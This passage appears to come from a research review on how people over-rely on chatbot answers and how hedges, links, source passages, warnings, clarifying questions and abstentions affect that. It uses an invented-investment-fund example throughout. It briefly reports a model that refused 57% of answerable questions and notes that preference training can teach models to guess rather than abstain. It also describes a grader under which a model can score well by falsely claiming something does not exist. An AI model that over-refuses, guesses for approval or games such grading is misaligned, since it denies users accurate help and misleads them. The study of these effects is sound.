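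| Percentage of questions people answered correctly | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong | Questions the AI got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 63.9 | 33.0 | 88.5 |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 72.8 | 47.8 | 90.2 |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 67.9 | 40.1 | 88.7 |
| No AI answers | 74.2 | 64.7 | 77.9 |

First-person hedges reduced the share of wrong answers people accepted from 67% to 52%, without making them reject more right ones. Impersonal hedges led to a smaller improvement, which may be due to chance. But people who saw hedged answers still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. The group without AI, nearly all of whom searched the web, finished faster than the group that saw unhedged answers.

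This is one of the few direct comparisons between AI answers and ordinary searching. Searching did better, mainly because the AI was wrong so often. On these figures, unhedged answers would improve people's overall accuracy if fewer than about 25% of them were wrong. With first-person hedges, the threshold rises to about 42%.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The first-person hedges seem to have made people more careful in general. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in that group were still correct 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. A chatbot that hedged mainly when it was wrong could help more. But first-person hedges made people less keen to use the system again, which gives companies a reason to avoid them.

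Small changes in wording can greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 68% of answers that began "I'm fairly sure it's" but only 4% of those that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The paper's percentages are all multiples of four, so the figure for each phrase is probably based on about 25 judgements.

A saver can take a hedge seriously and still not realize that the fund may not exist. For example, "I'm not sure, but it seems to be" followed by the name of a large firm suggests only that another firm may run the fund.

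### Links, explanations and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) then varied what accompanied a chatbot's answers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers. The chatbot, called Theta, was right on half of them. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
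|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 32.8% |
| An explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% |
| Links | 68.2% | 26.6% |
| An explanation and links | 76.9% | 20.1% |

Links reduced both overreliance and underreliance, whereas explanations made people accept more right and wrong answers. Chatbots that search the web usually provide both links and explanations, and with both, overreliance was almost as high as with the answer alone. The rates are high throughout because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a trial run.

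Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people gave the right answer 37% of the time if they opened a link and 24% of the time if they didn't. Careful people may open more links, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

The links in this experiment mostly led to accurate, relevant pages, which could show users that an answer was wrong. No such page exists for a fund that someone made up on the phone. A link would more likely lead to the website of the large firm that the chatbot named, and the saver would learn only that the firm is real.

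A missing source link may be a better clue. One participant called it "a red flag" that something was wrong "or can't be found", and 29 said they had gone against Theta when it gave no sources. But users may not notice that a source is missing, since the crowd workers who read planted errors were no less confident in replies without one.

People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. For example, Theta wrongly claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictions like this, compared with 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. Only three explanations contained contradictions, which the researchers had not planned, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other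 ways.

A short invented answer about a fund would probably contain no contradiction. The saver might find one by asking again in a new conversation and getting a different firm, but the experiment did not test this.

### Passages from the source

A system can show the parts of a document that best match its answer instead of linking to the document. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this with 162 people, who judged whether an AI had correctly extracted 15 facts from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the AI's answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another could open the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and the third could open an AI-written explanation.

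The last two columns are estimates that follow from the accuracy and acceptance rates of Irons and colleagues.

| What people could open | Seconds per correct judgement | Judgements that were correct | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | about 26% | about 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | about 19% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | about 60% | about 2% |

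The differences in overall accuracy may be due to chance, but the AI explanations clearly led people to miss more errors. People who read them accepted nearly every answer and still scored fairly well, because 70% of the answers were right.

The matching paragraphs come closest to restoring a sign that an answer may not exist. In one wrong answer, the AI placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. Searching the article for the best match to that answer could return only paragraphs about something else. Irons and colleagues suggest that people tended to reject an answer when the paragraphs did not settle whether it was right. This led them to reject some right answers, but it would help the saver, because three paragraphs about other funds would be a good reason to doubt the chatbot.

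The comparison put AI explanations at a disadvantage, because the researchers had instructed the AI to justify every answer, right or wrong, but told participants that the AI would check the answers. A more neutral AI might have misled people less. Paragraphs may also leave out too much when an answer summarises a whole article, such as a list of threats to a species. For such answers, people given the full article were the most accurate, although their lead over people given paragraphs may be due to chance.

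Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which participants had hardly looked at the supporting material, so the results describe people who look at it. Most of Theta's users never opened a link, so a chatbot would probably have to show the passages next to its answer. The experiment also used only questions that the articles answered, so a direct test of the fifth prediction could keep the same design and add questions the articles don't answer.

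### Warnings, and what happens when they are wrong

A chatbot can also describe the weaknesses of its own answer. *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (Łajewska, Spina and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 160 crowd workers each rated replies to ten questions. Most workers saw replies with a source and a statement of the system's confidence, and flawed replies could also carry a warning about their limitations. For half of these workers, the additions were wrong. The source did not support the reply, the confidence was low for good replies and high for bad ones, and the warning was irrelevant. For instance, a reply on a controversial topic might warn that its information could be out of date.

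Workers rated the misleading confidence statements lower than the accurate ones, but rated irrelevant warnings about as highly as relevant ones. No worker commented that a source failed to support the reply. Some praised misleading statements for encouraging critical thinking.

An irrelevant warning could harm the saver, even if it sounds responsible. For example, "Information about recently launched funds may be incomplete" gives a possible reason why a search found nothing, so the saver may decide that the fund is new rather than nonexistent.

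Workers rated replies without additions as the most useful, whether the replies were good or bad. The additions take effort to read and may make people more critical, so a low usefulness rating does not mean that a warning failed. The study measured ratings, not whether people accepted the replies, so its results don't show whether accurate warnings reduce overreliance. Łajewska and colleagues left out zero confidence because they thought a system with no confidence should just say that it had found no answer.

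### Asking the user questions

The older research gave reason to expect that a chatbot would help people more if it asked what they needed before answering. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, found that such questions can also make people less careful. They gave 180 people everyday tasks with fixed requirements, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person received three replies, two of which each broke one requirement.

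People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each reply, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the faulty replies without changes, while the others accepted 39%. They also accepted more of the sound replies (76%, compared with 61%), so the questions made them more accepting in general and no better at spotting faults. It was partly reasonable for them to accept more of the sound replies, because those replies took account of what they had just said they wanted.

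People were most likely to accept a faulty reply when the fault concerned something the assistant had asked about. For example, the assistant might ask whether people wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one that suited their answer but would take two weeks to arrive. People accepted 60% of replies with faults like this, compared with 43% when the fault concerned something else. They may have assumed that the assistant had dealt with that part of the task because they had told it what they wanted.

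The effect on the saver would probably depend on the question. "Do you want a regular income or long-term growth?" assumes the fund exists, and answering it might make the saver more willing to believe an invented reply. "Where did you hear about this fund?" would lead the saver to mention the phone call. Zheng and colleagues tested only questions about preferences.

In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that coached people in judging sources instead of answering their question. They asked 261 people a health question, such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag. People with an ordinary page of search results answered correctly 66% of the time. When the page also had an AI summary that the researchers had designed to give the wrong answer, 43% were correct. When it had both the same summary and the coach, 52% were correct. The nine-point difference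 between the last two groups could easily be due to chance, given their size.

The coach also took up time that people might have spent reading. Most people started with it, and their conversations lasted about three minutes on average. Only 42% of those who had the coach opened any search result, compared with 64% of those with the summary alone and 85% of those with ordinary results. Some wanted an answer, including one who told the coach, "if i knew that i wouldnt need you", but others enjoyed being made to think.

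People may also miss signs that something does not exist because they prefer pages that confirm what they asked about. In this study, search results whose preview text answered only "yes" were about twice as common as those that answered only "no", but they received 97% of the first clicks that went to either kind. The "yes" results may have ranked higher on the page. Still, if people do prefer confirmation, a chatbot that only lists evidence for and against the fund's existence may not get them to read the evidence against it.

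### Three meanings of "no answer"

The clearest sign of absence is an abstention, but a chatbot that abstains may mean three different things.

| Reply | What the claim is about | How the reply could mislead | What the saver should do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is no such fund" | The world | The fund may be real but obscure | Refuse the offer and report the caller |
| "I searched and found no such fund" | One search | The search may have missed it | Ask where the chatbot looked, then check the regulator's register |
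| "I don't know of such a fund" | The model's own knowledge | The saver may take it as evidence of fraud | Start with the register |

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose the saver thinks the fund is equally likely to be genuine or invented. If a chatbot says "I don't know of such a fund" for 60% of small genuine funds and 80% of invented ones, that answer raises the probability that this one is invented to only 57%. If a web search finds nothing for 10% of genuine funds and 95% of invented ones, finding nothing raises it to 90%. If the register omits 1% of genuine funds and all invented ones, a missing entry raises it to 99%. The saver therefore needs to know whether the chatbot's abstention is based on its own lack of knowledge, an empty web search or a missing register entry.

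Confusing the three would probably just make the saver too cautious, which is fairly safe. It is more dangerous for someone who asks whether a herbal remedy interacts with their blood pressure tablets. If they read "I found no studies of an interaction" as "There is no interaction", they may take both when they should ask a pharmacist, because perhaps nobody has studied the combination.

Some evidence suggests that the wording of a hedge affects what people take it to mean. Kim and colleagues asked people who had seen hedges why the system was sometimes unsure. Of those who saw first-person hedges, 21% blamed the system's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often mentioned poor information or a hard question (52% versus 41%). But the meaning may not affect whether people use the answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on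 the answer in 4% of cases whether the hedge was "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's" or "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

Tests of abstention do little to encourage models to distinguish between not knowing an answer and finding a problem with the question. Kirichenko and colleagues told the model that graded their test to count both "I don't know" and pointing out a problem with the question as abstentions. A similar grading instruction in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) lists different reasons for abstaining, such as an unknown answer or an unclear question, but requires only a yes or a no. A model could therefore get full marks for saying that an invented fund does not exist when it just doesn't recognise the name, and it might then say the same about a small fund that does exist.

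A chatbot that has not searched can usually justify saying only "I don't know of such a fund". After a search, it can report what it looked for and where, as patent examiners do. It can normally say that no such fund exists only if it has checked a source that should list every genuine one.

### Whether abstaining is worth the cost

Chatbots can also abstain when they should answer. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a large Llama model had the lowest hallucination rate in the answers it gave, but refused 57% of the questions it should have answered. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that adding an "Unknown" option made every model it tested abstain much more often. Without that option, the models answered most of the same questions correctly, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. An abstention can therefore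 result from how the question is phrased rather than from the model's inability to answer it.

Users dislike individual refusals, but these do not seem to lower their opinion of the system as a whole. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, participants gave the system similarly high overall ratings whether it refused none, two or four of their 18 questions. However, people with a strong need for definite answers rated a system that never refused 0.41 points higher on a five-point scale. These ratings came from one short, paid session, whereas someone at home could respond to a refusal by switching to another chatbot.

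Giving a reason for refusals helped when they were rare. With two refusals, adding that the system had found too little information or conflicting information raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. With four, the increase was small and may be due to chance. Which reason the system gave made no difference. The researchers had assigned the reasons arbitrarily, so even untrue reasons raised satisfaction.

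Developers often train models on people's preferences between individual replies. Since participants preferred even false answers to refusals, a model trained on such preferences could learn to guess, although people would have been just as happy with the system overall if it sometimes refused.

How often a chatbot should abstain depends on how harmful an unjustified answer is compared with an unnecessary refusal. When Xie and colleagues told models that abstaining was acceptable, abstention on unanswerable questions rose by 10 percentage points and accuracy on answerable ones fell by 1.5 points. If 50 of every 1,000 questions have no answer, that instruction would prevent about 5 unjustified answers and lose about 14 correct ones. It would be worthwhile if an unjustified answer did more than about three times as much harm as the loss of a correct one.

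The harm is far more than three times as great for the saver, who could lose £10,000, but it may not be for someone settling a bet about a film. A chatbot can also make an unnecessary abstention less harmful by reporting what it searched for and naming the register. A saver whose fund turns out to be genuine would then need only a few minutes to look it up.
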